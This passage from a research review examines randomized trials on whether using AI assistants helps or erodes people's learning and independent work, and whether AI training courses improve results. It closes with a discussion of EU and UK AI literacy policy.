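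The consultants didn't learn much about GPT-4 either. After a few hours of use, they were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the other group that it could solve each of four problems that were beyond it. Using the tool had apparently made them worse at choosing tasks for it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people, two using fraction problems and one using reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 beside the problems. It had been given the answers, so they could get one by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

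| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that check by copying its answers. In total, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weaker members. The second experiment screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

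People who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers and lost nothing by skipping, so part of the drop may reflect unwillingness to try. The comparison group had also just practiced on similar problems without help. I think these results are good evidence that people try less hard, or work less well, just after losing an AI, but not that the damage lasts, because nobody was tested again even an hour later.

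### Trials in which AI helped people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students did better on a test straight after studying if they had been allowed to study with AI. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about two thirds of that group did, nearly always ChatGPT with GPT-4o. No one could use AI on the test, and students who had been allowed to use it earlier scored 7 points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others.

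A week later, without warning, the students took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI. The group that had been allowed AI was still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations on the test and 0.24 on the essay. The interval for the test runs from about −0.01 to 0.44, so a lasting gain is likely but not certain.

More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on the first test. Excluding those who did reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so rule-breaking doesn't affect the later result.

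Both groups spent about the same time on the assignment, but those allowed AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. That probably helped them on a test of facts and concepts, but it might have helped less if the aim had been to learn to write.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports a trial that four law professors ran at the University of Minnesota with about 100 second- and third-year students. Each student first wrote a memo setting out a legal rule from five sources totaling 12 pages. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved their memos by 50 to 70 percent. Then, without AI, all the students answered closed-book questions and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's case. The professors had expected early use of AI to weaken later reasoning, but the students who had used it did no worse on the questions and better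 on the second memo.

Daniel Schwarcz, who also co-wrote the earlier study of law exams, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he thinks AI helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding stayed with them. His evidence is that their advantage on the second memo disappears after adjusting for the quality of their first.

A less flattering explanation is that students who had used AI had better notes to work from. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* points out that students could consult their first memo while writing the second. Adjusting for the quality of the first memo would remove that advantage too. The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of what students remembered, and the only safe conclusion from them is that AI did no harm.

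Time pressure may also have mattered. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources and write a memo. One of the professors replied that students without AI had enough time, since they used 69 minutes on average. But an average so close to the limit suggests that many students used nearly all the time they had. With more time, those without AI might have caught up.

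In the last stage, everyone revised the second memo with AI. Weak memos got better and strong ones got worse, but nobody revised without AI, so regression to the mean could explain some of both changes.

### AI as a tutor or a substitute

| Trial | Task | Aim or instructions | Effect of earlier AI use on unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Two programs | Finish quickly | Worse at once |
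| Wiles and colleagues | Data science problems | Solve the problems | No clear difference at once |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions or reading | Use AI however you like | Worse at once |
| Contractor and Reyes | Study and an essay | Learn the topic | Better at once, probably better after a week |
| Minnesota | Legal memo | Check AI against the sources | No worse on questions, better on a memo |

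The results may differ because some people used AI as a tutor, while others had it do the work for them. The Minnesota students were told to read the sources, check Gemini's answer and ask follow-up questions, while the programmers were told to hurry. The timing of the tests doesn't explain the difference, because all five trials tested people in the same session. The model doesn't explain it either, at least for the programmers and the undergraduates, since both groups had GPT-4o.

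Differences within the trials fit this explanation. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted 24 of those who had AI by how they used it. Twelve asked conceptual questions or asked the AI to explain its code, and they averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, close to the scores of people without AI. The other twelve let the AI write or fix the code and averaged about 33 percent. Programmers who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for those who handed the AI the whole task, so learning the library took little extra time.

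Among the undergraduates, 61 percent of AI users used ChatGPT mainly as a tutor. A week later they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the test than students without AI, though the evidence for that gain is weak (*p* = 0.095). Those who had ChatGPT do the work scored 0.24 standard deviations lower than students without AI, but there were only about six of them, and the difference could easily be due to chance. These students' first essays had earned much higher grades than those of students without AI, but that advantage was gone on the second essay.

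People in both trials chose how to use the AI, so the comparisons don't show that asking for explanations caused the better scores. A programmer who partly understands a library can ask a good conceptual question about it, while one who doesn't understand it may paste in error messages. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of a course on mathematical proof, students with less confidence in their own ability used the AI tools more.

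The second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much such differences can matter. People who reported asking GPT-5 for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, and those who reported asking for hints solved 76 percent. People who had access but reported not using it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for the group that never had access. Neither of these last two groups had worked with AI, so the 12-point gap must come mostly from differences between people who choose not to use an available AI and people in general. A short test beforehand had found no significant difference between the two groups.

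We can still infer from the random assignment that AI probably harmed the people who asked it for answers. They made up 61 percent of the AI group, so if AI neither helped nor harmed anyone else, they account for the whole 6-point loss, an average of about 10 points each. We can't tell whether the same people would have done better if they had been made to ask for hints.

To test whether the way people use AI affects how much they learn, researchers have to assign the manner of use at random. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this, for example by having the AI withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In four of them, steering people toward learning raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. One of those gave students written advice, and they pasted questions into the AI less often, but their exam scores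 didn't rise. Changing how people use AI may therefore not improve their learning if they don't put the effort into studying some other way.

The best known of the six, by Bastani and co-authors, also shows why the comparison group matters. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes the experiment, in which about 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered later exam scores by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions removed most of the harm. Students clearly learned more with it than with unrestricted access, but not clearly more than with no AI.

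*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested another remedy. Feedback that prompted people to think about how they were learning made them ask for fewer solutions, and they scored higher without AI afterwards. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on either outcome. However, access to AI without the feedback hadn't significantly lowered unaided scores.

AI can also teach well when it has no assignment to do for the student. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones on material from the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. The AI planned the lessons and set the practice problems. Learning gains were equivalent, defined as within 0.25 standard deviations of each other.

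How people used the AI therefore explains some, and probably much, of the disagreement between the trials. It can't explain all of it, because the tasks, incentives and tests also differed. Contractor and Reyes put the average effect across 14 other experiments at +0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those experiments used AI that researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average is weak evidence about an employee using an ordinary chatbot to meet a deadline.

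### Years of work instead of one afternoon

Contractor and Reyes in effect held study time fixed, but one of the main reasons people use AI is to save time. If AI makes each hour of study 20 percent more productive but people study for half as long, they learn 40 percent less (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found signs of this on a commercial learning platform, where study time and learning both fell after ChatGPT appeared. The study covers millions of interactions over almost three years, but nobody assigned the students to use AI or not.

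*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs in their practice records that AI was doing the practice for them. Ordinary users with stronger signs of this improved more slowly, but the same wasn't true of users who had qualified for elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so people who had let it replace their practice probably didn't qualify. Again, the findings don't show whether relying on AI slowed people's improvement or whether people who were improving slowly turned to AI.

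Experts may lose skill too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of experienced doctors whose clinics introduced AI that flags possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. That AI reads images and isn't a language model, and other things may have changed at the clinics over the same months.

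But experts may also be better placed to learn from AI. In a trial by Autor and co-authors, which Contractor and Reyes cite, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If that pattern is common, the people who most need to learn will learn least from AI. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes the tool as coming with training in how to use it, so the training may explain some of the improvement. In Argentina, by contrast, less educated people seemed to benefit slightly once the assistant was gone.

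None of the five main trials tested whether people who had learned less were later worse at directing AI. A programmer who scores 50 percent on a quiz about Trio can normally consult an AI when the code fails, and may manage well enough with its help. In Anthropic's coding sessions, users got most of the advantage from a working grasp of the problem, so the danger may be that AI stops beginners from gaining even that. Researchers could test this by giving Shen and Tamkin's two groups a faulty program written by an AI, letting both use an assistant, and counting how many people in each group find the fault.

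Coding agents could make the problem worse. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study sometimes spent minutes rereading the instructions and working out what to ask, and they may have learned something from that effort. Someone who gives an agent the whole task has less reason to make that effort.

Schwarcz still bans AI for his first-year law students, despite the results of his own trial. He thinks they have to learn to spot ambiguous language and anticipate counterarguments before they can use AI well, but he told the American Arbitration Association that he has no data on how AI affects these skills in the long term.

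## Does training people to use AI change their results?

Law students also took part in one of the few trials that isolate the effect of training. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 of them an issue-spotting exam, in which students identify the legal problems in a set of facts. One randomly chosen group worked without AI, another could choose to use a language model, and the rest could choose to use one after about ten minutes of training.

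Among students with access to the model, 41 percent of the trained ones used it, compared with 26 percent of the untrained ones. The trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained ones, a training effect (*Y*ₐₜ − *Y*ₐ) of roughly a third of a letter grade (*p* = 0.027).

The *p*-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.51 grade points. The training probably helped, but the benefit could have been as small as almost nothing or as large as half a letter grade.

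Students given access to the model without training didn't score higher than students with no AI, and they wrote shorter answers. But only about a quarter of them used the model, which weakens this as evidence against untrained use. If each user had gained half a grade point, the group's average would have risen by only 0.13 points, which would probably have been too small to detect in a trial of this size.

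### Wider use or better use?

Training can raise a group's average by getting more people to use AI or by helping people use it better. Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that the training mainly got more students to use the model, although the confidence intervals are wide. But simple arithmetic makes it hard to accept that wider use was the whole explanation.

Suppose the training didn't put anyone off using AI. The trained group then consisted of 26 percent who would have used it anyway, 15 percent who used it only because of the training, and 59 percent who didn't use it. If the training made no difference to students who didn't use the model, then

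0.15 × *a* + 0.26 × *e* = 0.27

where *a* is the average gain among the extra users and *e* is the average gain among those who would have used it anyway. The gain that each person needed depends on who benefited.

| Who benefited from the training | Share of the trained group | Average gain needed, in grade points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extra users | 15% | 1.8 |
| Only students who would have used AI anyway | 26% | 1.04 |
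| All users equally | 41% | 0.66 |
| Everyone, including students who didn't use AI | 100% | 0.27 |

A gain of 1.8 grade points would take a student from a C to slightly above an A-minus. In the trial by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4 raised the average grade by at most 0.24 points on any of the four legal tasks. It is hard to believe that ten minutes of training raised the grades of 15 percent of the class by nearly two letters, although a newer model might help more and weak students may gain more than average.

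The most likely explanation is that 0.27 is too high. Small trials reach statistical significance mostly when chance has pushed the estimate up, so their significant results tend to be too large. If the true effect were 0.03, the bottom of the interval, the extra users would need to gain only 0.2 points each, which is quite ordinary. The number of extra users is also uncertain. If the three groups were the same size, the increase of 15 percentage points in use amounts to about eight students. If training really increased use by 30 percentage points, each extra user would need to gain 0.9 points to produce an effect of 0.27.

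The training may also have improved how students used the model, or helped students who never opened it, for instance by reminding them how to structure an answer. The trial is decent evidence that brief training can help, but it doesn't show how it helps.

If training works mainly by getting people to try the tool, a manager deciding whether to pay for a course might achieve as much by asking people to try it. The benefit of training would also shrink as AI use spreads. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 94 percent of undergraduates already used generative AI for academic work. In a group like that, at most 6 percent could become new users, so any larger benefit from training has to come from better use.

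Using AI more helps only when the AI improves the work. A course that merely persuaded more BCG consultants to use GPT-4 on the misleading brand case would have led to more wrong recommendations.

### Showing firms where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports the largest effects. It examines whether the founders of 515 startups, who already had AI and knew how to use it, also needed help finding where it would be useful in their business. The paper calls this the mapping problem. In this report's terms, such help is training in choosing the task.

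*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a trial in which all the firms received access to leading models, credits to pay for them, and technical training. Randomly chosen firms also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Few trials have such a good comparison group, because both groups of founders had the same tools and spent time in workshops.

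Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that the firms were in a startup program run by INSEAD, the business school where Hyunjin Kim teaches. The case-study group had 255 firms and the comparison group had 260. Each week, both groups attended the same three-hour technical session and a one-hour workshop that differed between the groups. One case described a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers. Another company used AI to build several prototypes at once instead of one after another.

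Over about ten weeks, the firms that studied these cases found 44 percent more uses for AI (roughly nine instead of six) and completed 12 percent more tasks. They were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, a rise of 11 percentage points, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Only 1.6 percent of firms dropped out, so missing firms are unlikely to explain the results.

The revenue figure needs the most caution because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and a few very successful firms can raise an average a lot. Suppose 90 of 100 firms in each group earn nothing, while the other ten earn $10,000 each in one group and $19,000 each in the other. Average revenue is then 1.9 times as high in the second group, although most of its firms earn no more than those in the first. The smaller improvement in completed tasks is probably a better guide to what an ordinary firm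 could expect.

It was hard to predict which firms would gain most. thinkingaides notes in *The Mapping Problem* that the benefit didn't differ detectably with founders' technical background or with how well their firms were doing at the start. But detecting such differences takes much more data than detecting an average effect, so some may have gone unnoticed. In Kenya, though, owners whose businesses were already doing well seemed to get more from an AI assistant.

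The case studies taught founders about running a business, such as how another company tests several products at once, as well as where to use AI. One case described a company that had been able to put off raising venture capital, which could partly explain why founders in the case-study group planned to ask investors for 39.5 percent less money. The comparison group also learned about business, but from different examples.

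Buteau reports an estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent. The researchers got this figure by spreading the whole revenue gain over the extra uses, since 2.7 uses at 26 percent each compound to about 1.9 times the original revenue. This assumes that the case studies affected revenue only through AI, so the estimate isn't separate evidence that AI caused the growth.

Encouragement may have mattered as well as information. In *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the same three researchers registered a trial that varies both knowledge of AI and encouragement to use it. If encouragement accounts for much of the effect, the choice of cases matters less than having founders spend an hour every week thinking about what AI could do for them.

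Even so, this is the best evidence that training in AI use can improve results outside a test. The finding may not apply to large companies. A founder can change how the whole firm works within days, while an office manager who sees a better way to handle contracts may need approval from legal, purchasing and IT.

### Teaching people to write better prompts

Most AI courses teach people how to write instructions. Xiao and colleagues tested four ways of teaching this in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga in 2025. They wanted students to write prompts that would help them learn instead of just getting them the answer. In a good prompt, the student told the AI to act as a tutor, stated their level, supplied the code, explained what they found difficult, told the AI not to give the solution, and specified a way of teaching, such as hints.

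Some students read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. Others read comics in which a student wrote a good prompt, and a third group built a prompt from multiple-choice options. In the most demanding version, students chose each part and then wrote it in their own words, with automatic feedback from GPT-4o. The researchers graded the prompts by how many of the six elements they contained. All four groups had averaged about 24 percent at the start of the semester.

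| Instruction | Median time | Prompt score straight afterwards | Prompt score six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 32% | 31% | 67.2% |
| Comics with example prompts | 3 minutes | 64% | 39% | 70.8% |
| Choosing the parts of a prompt | 11 minutes | 69% | 40% | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing, with feedback | 37 minutes | 74% | 47% | 71.0% |

Three minutes of reading examples produced most of the immediate improvement, but much of it had disappeared six weeks later. Immediately after training, students who read the comics had improved by 31 points more since the start than those who read the reminder, but by the later test the difference was only 9 points. For students who wrote prompts with feedback, the lead fell from 43 points to 18. The benefits of more active practice seem to have lasted better, although those students also spent far longer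 on it.

Every student in the trial got at least the two-sentence reminder, so the trial can't establish Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that even the reminder produced a lasting improvement. Students took the first test in the first week of the semester and had the lesson in the eighth, which gave them seven weeks to learn about programming and AI. Some of the reminder group's 8-point improvement could have come from that experience or from having taken a similar test before.

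The scores also measure whether students included what the lesson had taught, not whether the AI's replies improved. The later test was a single question answered on paper, without AI. In that test, few of the students who had read the comics still included a role for the AI in their answers. The share of marks they earned for this had risen by 48 percentage points after the lesson, but six weeks later it was only 5 points above its level before the lesson.

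The final exam is a more useful outcome, and the four groups' scores didn't differ significantly. The gap between the students who wrote prompts and those who read the reminder was 3.8 points, with an implied 95 percent interval from about −0.8 to 8.4. The result therefore doesn't rule out a gain of 8 points, which would be worthwhile for 37 minutes of work. But the exam tested programming, and a lesson on prompts could improve scores only if students studied with AI often enough and learned more when they did.

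A smaller experiment found a large benefit. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering material using lecture slides, an AI assistant, or the assistant with a structured framework for prompting it. On a later test without AI, students who had used the assistant alone scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who had used slides, a negligible difference. Students who also had the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides group. Each group had only about 30 students, so the true benefit of the framework could be much smaller.

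The students in that experiment had the framework while they worked, so they didn't have to remember a lesson. The novices in Anand and Idan's trial who did somewhat better with a map of what to study also had it while they worked. Written guidance during the task may be more useful than a course taken six weeks earlier, but none of these trials compared the two directly.

Lessons in prompting are also no substitute for learning to check answers, as the overview in the BCG experiment suggests.

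### AI as a "thought partner"

Another kind of training is meant to change how people think about AI, so that they question it and work through several drafts instead of treating it as a search engine. Farach and colleagues tested this during a one-day training event with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot.

Each participant had to write a plan for answering three concerns about the company's use of AI: privacy, job losses and energy use. Beforehand, some took training that presented AI as a thought partner or "smart intern" and had them practice going back and forth with it. The others took standard training in Copilot's features and prompt writing. The trial compared two kinds of training, so it can't show whether either was better than none.

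GPT-4o-mini graded the plans out of 20, which was the measure of quality the researchers had planned to use. Plans from the thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.223). But 68 percent of the plans got full marks, which left little room to detect an improvement. This was largely because GPT-4o-mini graded leniently, since people who graded a sample of the plans gave them an average of 11.8.

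After seeing how many plans had full marks, the researchers compared the share of perfect scores. It was 77.0 percent with thought-partner training and 61.8 percent with standard training. The paper expresses this as an odds ratio of 2.07, which readers can easily mistake for a doubling of the chance of a perfect score. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

- With thought-partner training, 67 perfect plans and 20 others give odds of 3.35.
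- With standard training, 76 perfect plans and 47 others give odds of 1.62.

The odds ratio is 2.07 (3.35 ÷ 1.62), but the chance of a perfect score was only 1.25 times as high (77.0 ÷ 61.8). When success is common, an odds ratio looks much larger than the change in the success rate.

Even the smaller figure may not reflect any benefit from the training, because so many people never handed in a plan. Each group started with 194 employees, but 55 percent of the thought-partner group and 37 percent of the standard group submitted nothing. When those people are included, 34.5 percent of the thought-partner group produced a perfect plan, compared with 39.2 percent of the standard group, although that difference could also be due to chance.

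Farach and colleagues tried to work out how much the missing plans could matter. The standard group submitted 36 more plans than the thought-partner group. Suppose those 36 plans came from people who wouldn't have finished in the thought-partner group.

- If all 36 plans were perfect, removing them leaves 40 perfect plans out of 87, or 46 percent. Thought-partner training then raised the rate by 31 points.
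- If none of them was perfect, removing them leaves 76 out of 87, or 87 percent. Thought-partner training then lowered the rate by 10 points.

So the result is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate loss.

Timing was another problem, because the standard group had its session in the morning and the thought-partner group in the afternoon. Tired participants, slow computers or an early train home could have affected one group more than the other. The thought-partner group had also just finished a frustrating exercise, which may have made people less willing to do another.

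In that exercise, pairs of employees had half an hour to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. The morning pairs could work however they liked. The afternoon pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud, and have Copilot write the first draft from a transcript. Their plans scored 4.96 points lower out of 22 than the morning pairs' plans (interval 3.20 to 6.71).

This result is much firmer than the one for thought-partner training. More of the afternoon pairs failed to produce a plan (27 percent compared with 4 percent), but even the most favorable assumption about the missing plans leaves a loss of 3.34 points. The grader also preferred long documents and the morning pairs wrote more, so adjusting for length reduces the loss by about a third. Farach and colleagues note that the whole gap is about three times as large as the largest published time-of-day effects, though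 that comparison doesn't cover technical problems that happened only in the afternoon.

Technical problems were common. Of the 62 afternoon pairs that had written a plan and reported how they worked, 23 hadn't managed to meet. But even the 22 pairs that followed the procedure averaged 12.5, compared with 17.2 for the morning pairs. Copilot had to write from a conversation of at most half an hour, and it had little information about the company beyond what the two people mentioned. Choosing which parts of the work to give AI is part of the skill of using it, and a rule about when to use AI can take that choice away.

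The researchers work at Microsoft, but both groups used Copilot, so the trial could not directly make the product look good. The researchers also openly describe the study's weaknesses. Microsoft still has an interest in the idea behind the study, because a customer who blames poor training for disappointing results is less likely to cancel its licenses.

### Teaching people that AI makes mistakes

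Many courses warn people that AI can be wrong. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a very short lesson of this kind with 36 students in their last year of high school in Estonia. The lesson was a text with screenshots, which students read for about four minutes, explaining how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely. The comparison group read only a short general introduction.

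The students then tried to solve eight math puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw an answer from ChatGPT and decided whether to accept it. Half of these answers were wrong.

| | Full text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Accepted right answers | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Difference | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Students who had read the full text accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected more right answers, and that difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025). The warning apparently made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general, without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

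Like the skepticism in Beck and colleagues' study, that suspicion would do more harm with a more reliable model. Students who read the full text correctly decided whether to accept an answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other students. If only one answer in ten were wrong and acceptance rates stayed the same, those figures would be 62 and 77 percent.

The trial is too small to show that warnings never work. The text's true effect could have been anything from a 27-percentage-point reduction in accepting wrong answers to a 13-point increase. The researchers also left out five students who had read the full text in under 30 seconds, which probably removed careless readers from only one of the groups. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts, including one that took five minutes to read, did reduce over-reliance, but those experiments used simulated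 AI systems instead of ChatGPT.

People may know about the problem and still not act on it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software engineering students' own accounts and found that some knew AI could give them incorrect information but accepted the risk. Students said deadlines left them little control over how they worked, and some said looser deadlines gave them time to do their own research. These accounts are recollections rather than experimental evidence, but they suggest that a warning won't help someone who has no time to check.

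Practice in judging answers looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models work and fail, then practiced predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the reply, and deciding whether to revise the prompt or ask something else. Two days later, they did six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt they could use or replace, and half of these prompts left out important information.

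Students who had attended the workshop accepted fewer of these incomplete prompts than other students did (51.5 percent compared with 66.7 percent), and almost as many good ones. When they did accept an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other students. The workshop didn't include the science problems, so the students seem to have applied what they practiced to a new subject.

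Their answers improved much less than their behavior did, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 for the other students. Clerc and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.040), but their test compares students' ranks rather than average scores. The implied interval for the difference in averages is about −0.2 to 2.4 points, which is compatible with no gain.

The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so the students who attended may already have been better at science. The analysis also leaves out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. A randomized version that measures science ability beforehand would be worth running, because this is the only workshop here that had people practice spotting inadequate answers.

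### Which kinds of training have support

| Trial | What the training covered | Length | Comparison group | Main result | Delay before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Bao | Using AI on a law exam | About 10 minutes | Same access, no training | 0.27 grade points higher | Apparently none |
| Kim and colleagues | Cases of firms reorganized around AI | An hour a week for about ten weeks | General business workshops | 12% more tasks, 1.9 times the revenue | Measured during the program |
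| Xiao and colleagues | Prompts that help students learn | 3 to 37 minutes | Two-sentence reminder | Better prompts, no clear difference in exam scores | Six weeks |
| Farach and colleagues | AI as a thought partner | Part of one day | Standard Copilot training | No clear difference in quality | Same day |
| Clerc and colleagues | Judging answers and following up | Two hours | No workshop, not randomized | More follow-up questions, slightly better answers | Two days |
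| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works and fails | About 4 minutes | Short general introduction | More right answers rejected | None |

The evidence is strongest for helping people find uses for AI in their own work, though it comes from only one experiment. That startup experiment was large, lost few participants and measured results that matter to a business. There is also some evidence for giving a short introduction to people who seldom use AI. This costs very little, so even a small benefit could justify it, provided the tool is good at the work they do.

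Training in prompt writing reliably changes the prompts people write. Whether it changes their results depends on how much a better prompt improves the answer, which varies between tasks and models. Of the common approaches, warnings about AI's mistakes have the least evidence behind them. People seem to need practice with the kinds of wrong answers they will meet in their own jobs, but no randomized trial has yet shown that such practice helps them catch more errors. General lessons in using an AI tool may not even improve people's sense of its limits, given how overconfident BCG's consultants were about GPT-4 after a lesson and a few hours of use.

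In several of these trials, training improved the skills people were taught more than it improved their broader results. Clerc's students were about twice as likely to ask follow-up questions but scored only one point higher out of 20. The Toronto students who wrote prompts with feedback gained 43 points more on the prompt test than those who read the reminder, but their exam average was only 4 points higher. The startups found 44 percent more uses for AI but completed only 12 percent more tasks. Their revenue is the exception, but it is the least certain of those results. A course judged only by how well people do its own exercises will therefore usually look more effective than it is.

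None of these trials shows how long training should be. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours and the law students had ten minutes, but the two studies differed in almost every other way too. Only Xiao's trial varied the length, and the versions of the training also differed in how much students had to do. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of instruction, time spent made little difference to the immediate gains and no detectable difference six weeks later.

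Almost all of this evidence concerns chatbots. The startups' technical sessions covered agents, but both groups attended them, so the experiment can't show what effect they had. No trial here tested whether training makes people better at directing an agent.

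## How can an employer or government tell whether its AI training works?

Governments and companies now train far more people to use AI than researchers have tested, but mostly count participants. An employer with enough staff can find out whether a course improves people's work by running a fairly simple experiment.

### Europe's duty to train staff

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required organizations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Commission later proposed removing this duty. Parliament objected in March 2026 and suggested a softer version, which became law almost word for word, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

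The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) requires organizations to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers decided that a strict duty didn't suit every organization and that it put an extra burden on smaller firms.

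An employer can meet this duty without finding out whether anyone works better. Even under the stricter version, the European Commission told employers in *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, that they did not have to measure what staff know and could keep a record of training instead. It also said that people who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should be told about specific risks such as hallucination. Warning people about AI's mistakes is the kind of training with the least evidence behind it.

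Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, goes a little further. Its *AI literacy* recommends that employers record the content, length and participants of their training, and regularly evaluate whether it met its objectives. But employers set those objectives, so an employer that only aims for everyone to attend can show success with an attendance sheet.

The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) collects descriptions of programs from 28 organizations, including how each one monitors the effects. Four of them show the range of monitoring methods.

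| Organization | What it tracks | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Generali (insurance) | Participation, completion, skill gains, satisfaction, changes of role | About 40% of participants saw their role change |
| Booking.com (legal and public affairs staff) | How many people watch or listen, and how many join an internal AI group | High attendance at a later live session |
| EnBW (energy) | Participation, satisfaction, standardized tests | Better test results, without figures |
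| Asimov AI (software for legislative work) | Follow-up calls from the chief executive to customers | Customers feel more confident and competent |

None of the four describes comparing trained people with untrained people or counting errors in their work. EnBW's tests come closest, but scores can also rise because people practice at work or become familiar with the test. Generali's figure comes from a broad digital skills program that began in 2019, and people who want a new role may be more likely to sign up for courses.

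### The UK's million courses

The UK government aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports 1,001,147 completed courses since June 2025. That figure counts courses rather than workers, and one worker can complete several. It also includes courses that the 11 partner companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, gave their own employees, some of whom would probably have been trained anyway. By April 2026 the total had reached 1.7 million, according to Enterprise Nation, a small-business network in the program.

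Very few of those first million completions can have come through the program's website, the AI Skills Hub. PwC UK, which designed the site, reported just over 2,000 registered users after seven months. In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the department tracked the number of people and courses. In a reply recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister gave a newer figure of 65,965 registered learners and repeated the figure of a million courses, but didn't explain the tracking method.

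The method matters because an earlier government website, the skills toolkit, produced misleading figures. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, reports that the toolkit's statistics counted web hits as registrations and some three-minute views as completions. The education department eventually added a note, quoted by FE Week, that a completion "may simply represent that a user has accessed learning material". The new program may count more carefully, but outsiders can't check because DSIT doesn't publish figures for individual companies or courses.

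DSIT doesn't report any effect on the quality of people's work or the errors they make. It estimates that the program could add over £7.5 billion a year to the economy, but this figure assumes that training would raise the output of 10 million workers, which averages about £77,000 each, by 1 percent. A trial would have to measure the actual increase. DSIT calls the estimate highly uncertain and promises to monitor the program's economic returns.

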